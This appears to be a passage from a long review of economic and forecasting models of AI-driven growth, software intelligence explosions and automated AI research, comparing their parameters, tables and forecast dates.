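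The calibration depends heavily on automation rates judged by ChatGPT. Halving those rates cuts machines' advantage from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The paper is also a preliminary draft, and its numbers are still changing. It puts the advantage at 3 points or more across industries, while the February abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) gave at least 5 for a similar measure.

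To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model and assume it consists of the same kinds of tasks as the rest of the economy. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They simulate this loop at two speeds and under three assumptions about the long run: people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, their share approaches zero without reaching it, or machines eventually do every task.

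If machines keep improving as they have in private business, growth rises only from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. Growth is almost the same under all three tails for 75 years. After that, it explodes if machines can do everything, slowly approaches 19 percent a year in the middle case, and falls to about 0.5 percent a year if people keep 3 percent of tasks, because output then depends on how fast people get better at those tasks.

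If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, where their advantage is 9.5 points a year, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The infinity is an artefact of the equations, but it indicates when growth in the model becomes explosive. Jones's slides from May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), report newer runs of this case in which growth reaches 13 percent around 2040.

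The long-run results are fragile. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in a single number, Φ, and as long as it is below 1, growth in the middle case settles at

long-run growth = population growth × Φ ÷ (1 − Φ)

Φ is 0.95 when machines improve at the usual pace and population grows by 1 percent a year, which gives the 19 percent growth rate. Growth would be 9 percent if Φ were 0.90, and it would explode if Φ were 1. In the computer case, Φ is about 2. The slow growth predicted for the next few decades is more robust than any of these results, provided that AI continues the historical pace of automation.

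### Output at 90, 99 and 100 percent

Suppose AI supplies a thousand times as much labour as before on every task it can do. Davidson's ten trillion AGIs would be roughly enough to do this. The table shows the factor by which output rises under three values of σ, assuming no extra equipment is needed.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | What displaced workers do | 90% of tasks | 99% of tasks | 100% of tasks |
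|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (Davidson) | Move to remaining tasks | 277 | 958 | 1,000 |
| 0.67 (Davidson) | Stop working | 61 | 586 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 (Korinek and Suh) | Move to remaining tasks | 92 | 917 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 (Korinek and Suh) | Stop working | 10 | 91 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | Move to remaining tasks | 27 | 612 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | Stop working | 2.7 | 7.2 | 1,000 |

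If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3 and workers stay in their original tasks, AI that can do 99 percent of tasks multiplies output by only about seven, and automating the last 1 percent adds more output than automating the first 99. If workers move to the tasks AI can't do, each of those tasks gets a hundred times as much labour, and automating the last 1 percent matters far less.

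Jones and Tonetti's best-known illustrations don't count what displaced workers would produce in other jobs. They calculate that infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 percent or less, and that infinite productivity at all cognitive work, which earns about a third of national income, would raise it by 18 percent. If the people who did that cognitive work moved to other jobs and doubled the labour there, the same formula would give a gain of about 48 percent. An accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician, so the 18 percent figure is a better guide to the first few years than to the eventual effect.

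Growth in Jones and Tonetti's main simulation is still only 2.5 percent in 2075 because machines take over the remaining tasks slowly. Weak links alone can't explain such low growth, since even the 27-fold gain in the table is enormous. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor's response to a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because the blogger expects much earlier automation.

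Researchers from both sides have since worked on a common model. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, set σ at 0.5, consider only the years to 2030, and assume no rapid advances in robots. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the American economy is growing by 15 percent a year. They don't estimate how likely this scenario is, but it shows that a model with weak links can still produce very fast growth if AI takes over tasks quickly enough.

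### Which objections to explosive growth hold up

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, review nine reasons why AI that can replace most human labour might not raise world economic growth to 30 percent a year. They judge each one either unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it:

- **Unlikely:** regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, AI that is too unreliable to deploy, and failures of economic statistics.
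- **Very unlikely:** research that is harder than expected, people's preference for human service, the record of earlier technologies, and physical limits.

The objections might still succeed in combination, though many of them are likely to succeed or fail together. If σ is very low, for example, any task that AI can't do matters more, whatever the reason AI can't do it. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do most or all work.

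They find slow automation among the more compelling objections. The argument is that some tasks may need many orders of magnitude more compute or data to automate than others, so the economic gains would arrive over several decades. Robotics is an obvious candidate for the most demanding tasks. If output rises 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth averages only 12 percent a year.

They first reply that no detailed investigation supports a gap that wide. The largest plausible gap they know of is about ten OOMs, which they think the world would cross in 30 to 40 years at the slowest. But they cite Cotra's and Davidson's investigations, so their reply doesn't independently support Davidson's estimate.

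They also argue that slow automation would still end in explosive growth, because the last tasks are worth much more than the first. If AI took over 1 percent of the original tasks every year, growth would be modest at first. But with σ at 0.5 and plentiful machines, it would exceed 30 percent a year during the last eight years, when the tasks automated each year are more than a tenth of those remaining. With σ at 0.3, growth would exceed 30 percent only in the last five years.

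This works only if AI keeps taking over tasks at a steady rate until none are left. Jones and Tonetti's estimates suggest that automation has slowed instead. Machines took over 22 percent of tasks between 1950 and 1975, 17 percent between 1975 and 2000, and 9 percent between 2000 and 2023. This limited record suggests that the remaining tasks would be automated more and more slowly, though AI might break the pattern, since earlier machines weren't built to do everything a person can.

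The two pairs of economists also disagree about σ. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 0.45 to 0.87 plausible, based on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital, and they call a value of one third conservative. Jones and Tonetti reply, in effect, that such studies overstate σ because they partly measure firms moving whole tasks from people to machines. Their argument seems right, and it supports a lower value.

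Even a low σ may not prevent explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if people insist on human labour for a quarter of all tasks and σ is one third, automating the rest can raise output eightfold. Growth would average 30 percent a year if that increase took about eight years, and 7 percent if it took 30.

### Does doing 90 percent of tasks soon lead to the rest?

Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could bring a radically unfamiliar future within this century, but he considers the last tasks left to automate the weakest point in his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he asks what would follow if AI could automate only 99 percent of what scientific and technological progress requires. Davidson answers that faster research and more investment would soon take AI from 90 percent of tasks to all of them.

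Korinek and Suh obtain a version of this result when they let AI automate research. In their extension, growth explodes once

(share of research tasks automated) ÷ [(share of production tasks left for people) × (1 − θ)] > 1

where θ is lower the faster ideas get harder to find. If AI does half of research and θ is −2, the value that Jones and Tonetti use, the explosion begins when machines do 83 percent of production. Nobody has to automate the last tasks first. But for this calculation Korinek and Suh set σ to 1, which removes the weak links, because enough machine labour on some tasks can then make up for any shortage on the others.

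Davidson keeps the weak links in his model, so his answer holds only if AI can automate the remaining tasks too. One of its assumptions is that more effective compute would make this possible. Faster research on chips and algorithms does little for a task that can't be automated without a safe robot, years of new data or a change in the law. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading gradually more than 20 years after the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless cars.

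Davidson also has to assume that the last tenth of research tasks doesn't hold back research itself. Suppose AI has unlimited labour for the other nine tenths, and that progress rises in proportion to research input. With σ at 0.3, research goes 27 times as fast if human researchers move to the remaining tasks, and 2.7 times as fast if they don't. The table shows how long it would take to reach the hardest task if people alone could raise effective compute by 0.4 OOMs a year.

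| Distance to the hardest task | People alone | 2.7 times as fast | 27 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 5 years | 22 months | 10 weeks |
| 20 OOMs | 50 years | 19 years | 22 months |

Davidson's answer holds up even with strong bottlenecks if full automation is near. If it is far away, the answer depends on how much research speeds up, and the proportional assumption gives a high estimate of that speedup. Korinek, Jones and colleagues find that automated research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030 even in their extreme scenario, because research still has to wait for physical tasks. They call this a likely lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

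Jones and Tonetti include that feedback, so they agree with Davidson about its direction. In their fast case, it is strong enough to make income explode even though the share of tasks left for people approaches zero without ever reaching it. But if people permanently keep 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve, however much research machines do.

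## Models in which AI software research feeds on itself

Growth economists worry about the last few tasks that AI can't do. A newer group of models avoids this problem by covering only the AI software industry and starting from the point when AI can do all of its research. These models also hold the number of chips fixed, which leaves a single feedback loop in which better software lets the same chips do more research, and that research further improves the software.

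If the loop makes progress faster and faster, it produces a "software intelligence explosion." *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines whether this would happen. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates how far it would go. The research organisation Forethought published both papers.

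### The condition for acceleration

Eth and Davidson start with a toy example. A company's chips can run one automated researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of AI software, after which the same chips can run two automated researchers. Later ideas are harder to find. Suppose the second doubling takes three papers and the third takes four and a half. Two researchers finish the second in a month and a half, and four researchers finish the third in about five weeks. Progress speeds up even though every doubling takes more work than the last. But if the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the doublings take two months, then three, then four and a half, and progress slows.

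What matters is whether the work needed for a doubling grows faster than the workforce. The general version uses the same research formula as GATE, with labour in place of spending and S for software efficiency:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(−φ) × (research labour)^λ

Here φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up progress. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling S doubles the labour, so labour is proportional to S:

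growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ − φ)

The growth rate therefore rises as software improves only if λ is larger than φ, or in other words if

r = λ ÷ φ > 1

As before, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. If r is exactly 1, efficiency keeps doubling at a constant rate.

Each doubling takes 2^(φ − λ) times as long as the one before it. The exponent equals λ × (1/r − 1), so for any given r, a smaller λ keeps the doubling times closer to constant. The table shows how long software takes to become about a thousand times as efficient (ten doublings) when the first doubling takes two months. The first and last rows with λ = 1 are the two cases in the toy example.

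| r | λ = 1 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 7.5 months | 14 months |
| 1 | 20 months | 20 months |
| 0.63 | 19 years | 3 years |

With λ at 0.3, doubling the workforce speeds up research by only 23 percent, so an explosion takes longer to build. A fizzle also takes longer, because keeping r at 0.63 with a smaller λ means that the difficulty of finding ideas rises more slowly.

Software can improve quickly for a year even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. By their rough estimate, AI was already improving at a similar pace from software and chips combined.

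### Estimating r from past research

Researchers can estimate r before AI does any of the work by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The best data come from image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI estimated r for this field at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, using the number of people who published papers in it as the measure of research effort. Its central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem.

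Eth and Davidson also made a much cruder estimate of r for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large problems improved by 28 percent a year over several decades, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year, which gives an r of 4. They warn readers to be especially suspicious of this figure.

None of these figures measures quite what the models need, so both Forethought papers adjust them. Davidson and Houlden give each step:

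| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Developers can use efficiency gains to train more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and tools bring further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to design new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Ideas will be harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

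The adjustments matter more than the data. For the first adjustment, Davidson and Houlden multiplied by 2, between the 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by evidence on human productivity. Had they used 1.7, the final figure would have been about 1.0, right at the threshold. The width of their range, 0.4 to 3.6, is reasonable given how little is known.

Eth and Davidson estimate that r is roughly 1 to 4 before accounting for the fixed stock of chips, and 0.5 to 2 after. They tentatively estimate a 30 to 60 percent chance that software progress would keep accelerating if the stock of chips were fixed and people did nothing to prevent it.

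*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence a year and a half later. The review, led by the research institute GovAI, cites newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI research. Their central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the subfields the 90 percent interval extends below 1. The review concludes that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an explosion, although the data are limited. Eth and Davidson are among its authors, so its agreement with the Forethought papers isn't independent support.

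Chan and colleagues describe a mismatch in the data more explicitly than the earlier papers do. The estimates of r measure how much less computing it takes to train a system, but the size of an automated workforce depends on how much computing it takes to run one. Nobody knows whether research improves both at the same rate. They also point out that researchers have tested these growth equations mainly on industries growing by a few percent a year.

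### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

While researchers were making the algorithms in these studies more efficient, they were also getting more computing power every year. Some of the progress credited to the researchers may have come from larger experiments. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, brings large gains when trained with a lot of computing power but fairly small gains otherwise. If many other discoveries are like this, r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing.

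Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If researchers could train a system the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with one could run experiments at that scale. But by then the best systems would be far larger, and experiments at GPT-3's scale might no longer be informative. If useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, better algorithms don't let the same chips run more of them, because developers use those algorithms to build larger systems and each experiment then has to be larger too.

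According to Chan and colleagues, a 2025 analysis by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that the loop can't produce an explosion in this case, though the data were limited. The constant-elasticity function shows why that could happen. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally, AI supplies 900 times as much labour, and the number of experiments stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, as Davidson and Houlden assume, research input rises 30-fold and keeps rising as the workforce grows. With Davidson's 2023 value for tasks, a ρ of −0.5, it rises 3.7-fold and can never rise more than fourfold. More labour then adds almost nothing, and because ideas keep getting harder to find, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last.

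Eth and Davidson point to small experiments and better prompts, as Davidson did in 2023, and add that the field could change its methods. For decades, methods that use a lot of computing have beaten those that rely on human ingenuity, but over that time computing got cheaper much faster than the number of researchers grew. If labour became abundant and computing stayed fixed, it might become worthwhile to design systems by careful reasoning instead of trial and error.

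These replies are plausible, but nobody has shown that they would be enough. The historical estimates of r can't settle the question, because labour and computing grew together. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, which seems right, and that makes this question the weakest point in the case for a software explosion.

Training data could be another constraint. Internet text is growing too slowly to support the current pace of progress after 2028. Developers increasingly train AI on its own attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check, which works well for mathematics and code. Chan and colleagues think this method also suits AI research, because AI can quickly test whether a change helped. Biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from laboratories, so AI that improved very quickly at AI research might improve more slowly in other fields.

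### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden turned the formula into a simulation. They assume that a company replaces every human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, and never pauses to check that its systems are safe. They then draw four inputs at random:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
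| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effect of a larger workforce, λ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 OOMs | 11 OOMs | 16 OOMs |

The median for λ combines two guesses. The first is an exponent of 0.6, because researchers get in each other's way. The second is that half of software progress comes from experiments, which don't increase, so the exponent is halved to 0.3.

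The initial speed-up is how much faster progress becomes on the first day with 900 times as much labour. In a simple calculation, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and making each of them 30 times as fast multiplies it by another 30^0.5, or 5.5. The combined speed-up is about 15 times. Survey answers from five AI researchers imply about ten times. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of eight because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements. That median is close to the tenfold speed-up behind Davidson's 2023 claim that superintelligence would follow full automation within a year.

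To estimate how much software can still improve, they start by comparing AI training with human learning. They estimate that a person's learning up to age 30 takes about 10^24 FLOP, and they assume that developers will use about 10^28 FLOP to train the first AI able to automate AI research. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore be an improvement of about four orders of magnitude, or between two and six given the uncertainty.

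They then estimate how far human learning is from the best possible. People see very little data for the size of their brains, spend much of their time on things unrelated to their work, and can't copy their knowledge into another brain. Multiplying guesses for seven such handicaps gives another 4 to 14 OOMs, and they cut the upper figure to 10 in case they had counted some gains twice. Their total of 6 to 16 OOMs is far above GATE's limit of four, even though GATE starts counting earlier, in 2025. They call this input a "massive remaining uncertainty."

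In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero when software reaches its limit. Starting from 1.2, r drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to that limit. With the median inputs, progress therefore accelerates only for about the first two orders of magnitude of improvement.

Davidson and Houlden report their results in years of AI progress at the recent pace. One year corresponds to a tenfold increase in effective compute, of which they attribute half to software and half to more computing:

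| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

For comparison, AI went from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT in about three years, and from there to o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, in another three. The simulated progress would start from AI that already matched human researchers, and more chips would add to that progress.

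Most of the 60 percent comes from the initial speed-up, not the feedback loop. If software progress ran at eight times its old pace for a year, it would deliver eight years of software progress, or four years of AI progress overall. The loop only has to keep the pace from falling much. For ten years of progress in one year, r has to stay high through a large amount of software progress, or the initial speed-up has to be near the top of its range. Someone could therefore doubt that r is above 1 and still accept the first row of the table, but not if they expected experiments to limit the initial speed-up to two or three times.

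Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* worried that its formal presentation would make rough guesses look like evidence. That worry is reasonable for the probabilities, which mostly reflect the ranges chosen as inputs. The simulation is more useful for showing which guesses most affect the results.

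Chan and colleagues consider a case with no initial speed-up. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates gives a λ of 1.40 and a φ of 1.01, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. The first takes four and a half months, as long as training efficiency has recently taken to double. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

This result depends heavily on λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas models of this kind usually assume that additional researchers hinder each other. With the same r but Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.3, a tenfold acceleration takes six years instead of 17 months. It also takes about 40 doublings, or 12 OOMs, which may be more improvement than is possible in software.

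### How long one trip around the loop takes

If every improvement required a new training run, which can take three months or more, the loop could go no faster than those runs allowed. Eth and Davidson think this would probably delay an explosion without preventing it, as long as developers keep using some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90 percent as long as the one before, the total training time never exceeds 20 months, however many runs there are. If each later run takes 75 percent as long, the limit is eight months. Davidson separately estimated that retraining would make it take up to three times as long to get from automated AI research to strongly superhuman AI.

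Davidson and Houlden ran a version of their simulation in which training time has to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. In a typical explosion, the pace doubles after every five doublings of software, so using one extra doubling to speed up training makes little difference. The probabilities changed by no more than two percentage points.

That test is weaker than it looks because it covers only changes in pace after the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden count software as doubling every three months before automation, so an eightfold speed-up means a doubling every 11 days, or about eight doublings during a three-month training run. For that to be possible, either training runs must already be much shorter, or most of the early gains must come from changes that don't need a new run. Davidson and Houlden say their estimate of the initial speed-up takes training time into account,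 but a reader who doubts this has reason to assume a lower speed-up.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) focuses on what Ord calls the generation time, the time it takes to go around the loop once. The usual equations treat improvement as continuous, and when r is above 1 they imply infinite progress by a fixed date. In the toy example with r at 1.7, that date is eight months after the start, and the 20th doubling takes about six hours. In practice, AI improves in steps, because somebody has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work.

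Ord proves that with steps like these, progress can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If there is some minimum time per step, no improvement per step is large enough to make progress infinite in a finite time. Growth can still be faster than exponential, for instance if each generation brings a larger percentage improvement than the one before. Suppose monthly growth in some measure of AI's ability rises from 10 percent to 20 and then 30. Ord shows that growth can follow this pattern forever without the measure becoming infinite, although the standard equations would suggest that it would.

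Both Forethought papers assume that software has limits, but Ord thinks the minimum time needed to produce each generation would slow an explosion first. He expects progress to speed up as machines replace people in the development process, then settle into a fast but steady exponential once the generation time stops falling, and level off only later as software nears its limits. The speed of the steady phase would depend on the shortest possible step. If each step makes software 20 percent more efficient, monthly steps improve it ninefold in a year, and weekly steps improve it 13,000-fold. Some steps, such as rewriting an AI system's instructions, can take seconds, but Ord expects such changes to stop helping quickly unless developers also improve the underlying model.

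### Naam's estimate of a weak loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Naam (2026) argues that on the best current data, the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly by the standards of other technologies, but only because people keep putting in exponentially more resources. He adds that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that he could be too.

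If by the strength of the loop he means r, he estimates it at 0.1 to 0.2, which is below Davidson and Houlden's range. Epoch AI estimates that the training efficiency of language models has doubled about every eight months. With r that low, research effort would have had to double five to ten times in each of those periods, which is hard to reconcile with the number of researchers. The estimate is easier to defend if growing compute, rather than researchers' work, produced most of the gains. The disagreement may therefore be mainly about how much experiments matter.

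Naam also argues that progress shows no sign of accelerating. This is weaker evidence, because the Forethought models don't predict that the loop would sustain itself yet. If AI supplies a share f of research labour, in the sense that doubling AI's contribution multiplies total labour by 2^f, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

f × r > 1

If r is 1.2, f must exceed 83 percent. Chan and colleagues agreed with Naam that the gains from automation had not reached the threshold by September 2026, but thought the newest systems were probably getting close.

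Both call for better data, and AI companies already have some of it. Chan and colleagues propose that governments require companies to report how they divide research spending between people, computing for experiments, and computing to run AI researchers. Those figures would help separate the contribution of labour from that of experiments, which counts of published authors cannot do.

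## The AI Futures Project's model from automated coding to superhuman AI

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of a very fast takeoff. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats writing code and choosing experiments as separate kinds of research labour, because AI might master one well before the other. Most models of software research combine them into one quantity.

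Like the FTM, the model multiplies training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute, and it makes software improvements harder to find over time. But it follows a single leading AI company and leaves out the rest of the economy, so it has no counterpart to Davidson's 20 percent of cognitive work. Instead it marks progress with milestones, most of which compare AI with the company's own staff:

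| Milestone | What AI can do | How the project defines it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | All of the company's coding | With AI coders and no human ones, the company goes as fast as with human coders and no AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | All of its AI research | AI chooses experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of copies of the best researcher |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as top experts | After three months of preparation, AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
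| Superintelligence (ASI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, far better than anyone | AI's lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional |

AC and SAR are defined by how the AI would perform in a present-day company, so the standard doesn't rise as companies speed up. An Automated Coder only has to match human engineers, and a company that used both would already be faster. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes the AC milestone more simply, as the point where a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

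TED-AI comes closest to Davidson's 100%-AI, though it covers only remote jobs. It also only has to be able to do any tenth of those jobs at once, using half of the country's AI chips.

### Dating the Automated Coder

The model takes the leading company's future computing power and staff numbers from a fixed projection. It also requires an estimate of the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. Davidson and Epoch AI based their training requirements on comparisons with the brain, but the AI Futures Project thinks benchmarks now provide better evidence. It first used the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long a person would need to do them.

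Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, first guessed three years of human work, then lowered this to one year in April 2026 because a new Claude model had impressed him. The shape of the time horizon trend affects the forecast even more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing one parameter, which sets whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier, can move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049.

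In August 2026 the project therefore added other methods, and it now gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. A simple version assumes that the uplift above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder:

months to AC = 5 × log₂[(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)] ≈ 21

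That suggests an Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028. The uplift threshold is still a guess, but it affects the date less than the guess about time horizons does. Setting the threshold at 40 would delay the arrival by only about five months.

### Research taste

Once AI writes all the code, faster coding soon stops helping much, because the company has limited computing power for experiments. To speed up further, it has to get more out of each experiment. The project calls this skill research taste, which includes setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

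The model measures research taste in standard deviations above the median researcher at the company. It assumes that AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimate of this number was 3, Brendan Halstead's was about 2.7 and Eli Lifland's was 2.3. The project based its original estimate on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures.

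Suppose the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, which is about right for the best of a thousand people. The forecasters think the best researcher gets about four times as much from each experiment as the median one. Each standard deviation then multiplies the value of an experiment by about 1.6. At Kokotajlo's rate, AI that starts with the taste of a median researcher improves as follows:

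| Years of progress at the 2025 pace | Standard deviations above the median | Value of each experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 (best human researcher) | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 9 | 64 |

After full automation, more effective compute only adds labour in the FTM. In the AI Futures Model, AI's research taste can also keep improving beyond the best human researcher's, and each improvement makes the same experiments more valuable. The last row of the table corresponds to a further milestone, the Superintelligent AI Researcher, whose lead over the best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one.

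The years in the table are years of progress, which take less calendar time as AI speeds up research. If AI doubles the pace, a year of progress takes six months.

There is little evidence about research taste beyond the human range. Only about one person in nine billion billion would be nine standard deviations above the median, so the project defines that level by imagining researchers sampled from parallel Earths. It also assumes that taste has a limit, which would reduce the largest figures in the table. But nobody knows whether taste far beyond the best human's would keep making experiments more valuable at a similar rate.

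Better taste might be enough to make progress accelerate without more computing. With Lifland's median inputs from December 2025, each doubling of effective compute raises the value of an experiment by 19 percent, but it also makes the next doubling of software efficiency 24 percent harder. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes about 5 percent longer than the one before. Taste needs about four such doublings to double itself, so each doubling of research speed takes

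2^(0.315 ÷ 0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

times as long as the last. In the terms of the software-feedback models, this is an r of about 0.8, below the threshold for an explosion.

The inputs are uncertain enough that doublings get faster in 38 percent of the simulations. Even when they don't, takeoff can be fairly quick because the company's computing supply keeps growing in the model. This is an advantage over simulations that hold the number of chips fixed.

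### Eighteen months at full speed

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports the project's estimate that going from an Automated Coder to TED-AI takes about 1.5 years at full speed, meaning that regulation doesn't slow the company down and that it divides its compute in the usual way. Because TED-AI is close to 100%-AI, these 1.5 years probably cover the later part of the period that Davidson expected to take three years. They don't include the step from TED-AI to superintelligence.

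Progress over the 18 months would be very uneven. Gan, an economist, built a simplified version of the model in which the company's computing doubles every six months and TED-AI does research ten times as fast as an Automated Coder (AC) on the same chips. If research speed rises with the square root of computing, AI takes about 15 months to get halfway from AC to TED-AI and only three more to get the rest of the way. Anyone who extrapolated from the pace of the first year would greatly overestimate the time remaining.

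With Lifland's inputs from December 2025, the model's median run took five years to get from an Automated Coder to superintelligence, but 26 percent of runs took less than a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo both expected a faster takeoff than the simulations suggested. Lifland's personal median was two years, and Kokotajlo's was 1.5. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff than on the date of the Automated Coder.

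The original model let new algorithms improve AI without any delay for training a new system, which made very fast takeoffs too likely. The project corrected this in August by adding the delay, and the modeled takeoff became somewhat slower.

### The November 2026 update

In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than he expected. The August changes made little difference to the forecast dates.

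Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much bigger revision in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they changed one input, their estimate of how much AI is already speeding up AI progress. Based on METR's assessment of Anthropic, they estimated that progress was running at 1.7 times the historical pace. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4 percent.

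Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast requires making employees much more than 1.7 times as productive, because experiments also limit progress. If the rate of software progress rises with the 0.3 power of labour, as Davidson and Houlden assumed, a 1.7-fold increase takes almost six times as much labour.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

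| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's effect on research per unit of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Toy model by Davidson, if software progress can feed on itself | During 2027 |
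| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

All of the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. Before the update, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029.

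The February date deserves the least weight. To get it, the forecasters kept their old model and discarded every run in which AI wasn't already speeding up progress by 1.7 times. The remaining runs were very unlikely under that model, and in the typical one AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates became later, because most of the remaining runs had been accelerating faster than that. Discarding runs can't fix the original model if its structure was wrong. The forecasters investigated why it had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

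The other methods avoid this problem, but several rely on evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement means less than agreement among six independent estimates would. Most also leave out any further acceleration from automation, which would make their dates too late.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn 2026) provides some direct evidence about research taste. It gave 20 AI models eight open-ended research problems and had a fixed AI coder run the experiments they designed. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.4). The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, versus every 14 months before that.

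In the example above, taste that improves by three standard deviations a year doubles the value of an experiment every six months. At twice the 2025 pace of progress, the doubling time falls to three months, which matches the recent trend in Sherburn's results. However, the models' final scores don't show this acceleration. The test also provides the research problem, so it doesn't measure whether AI can tell which problems are worth solving.

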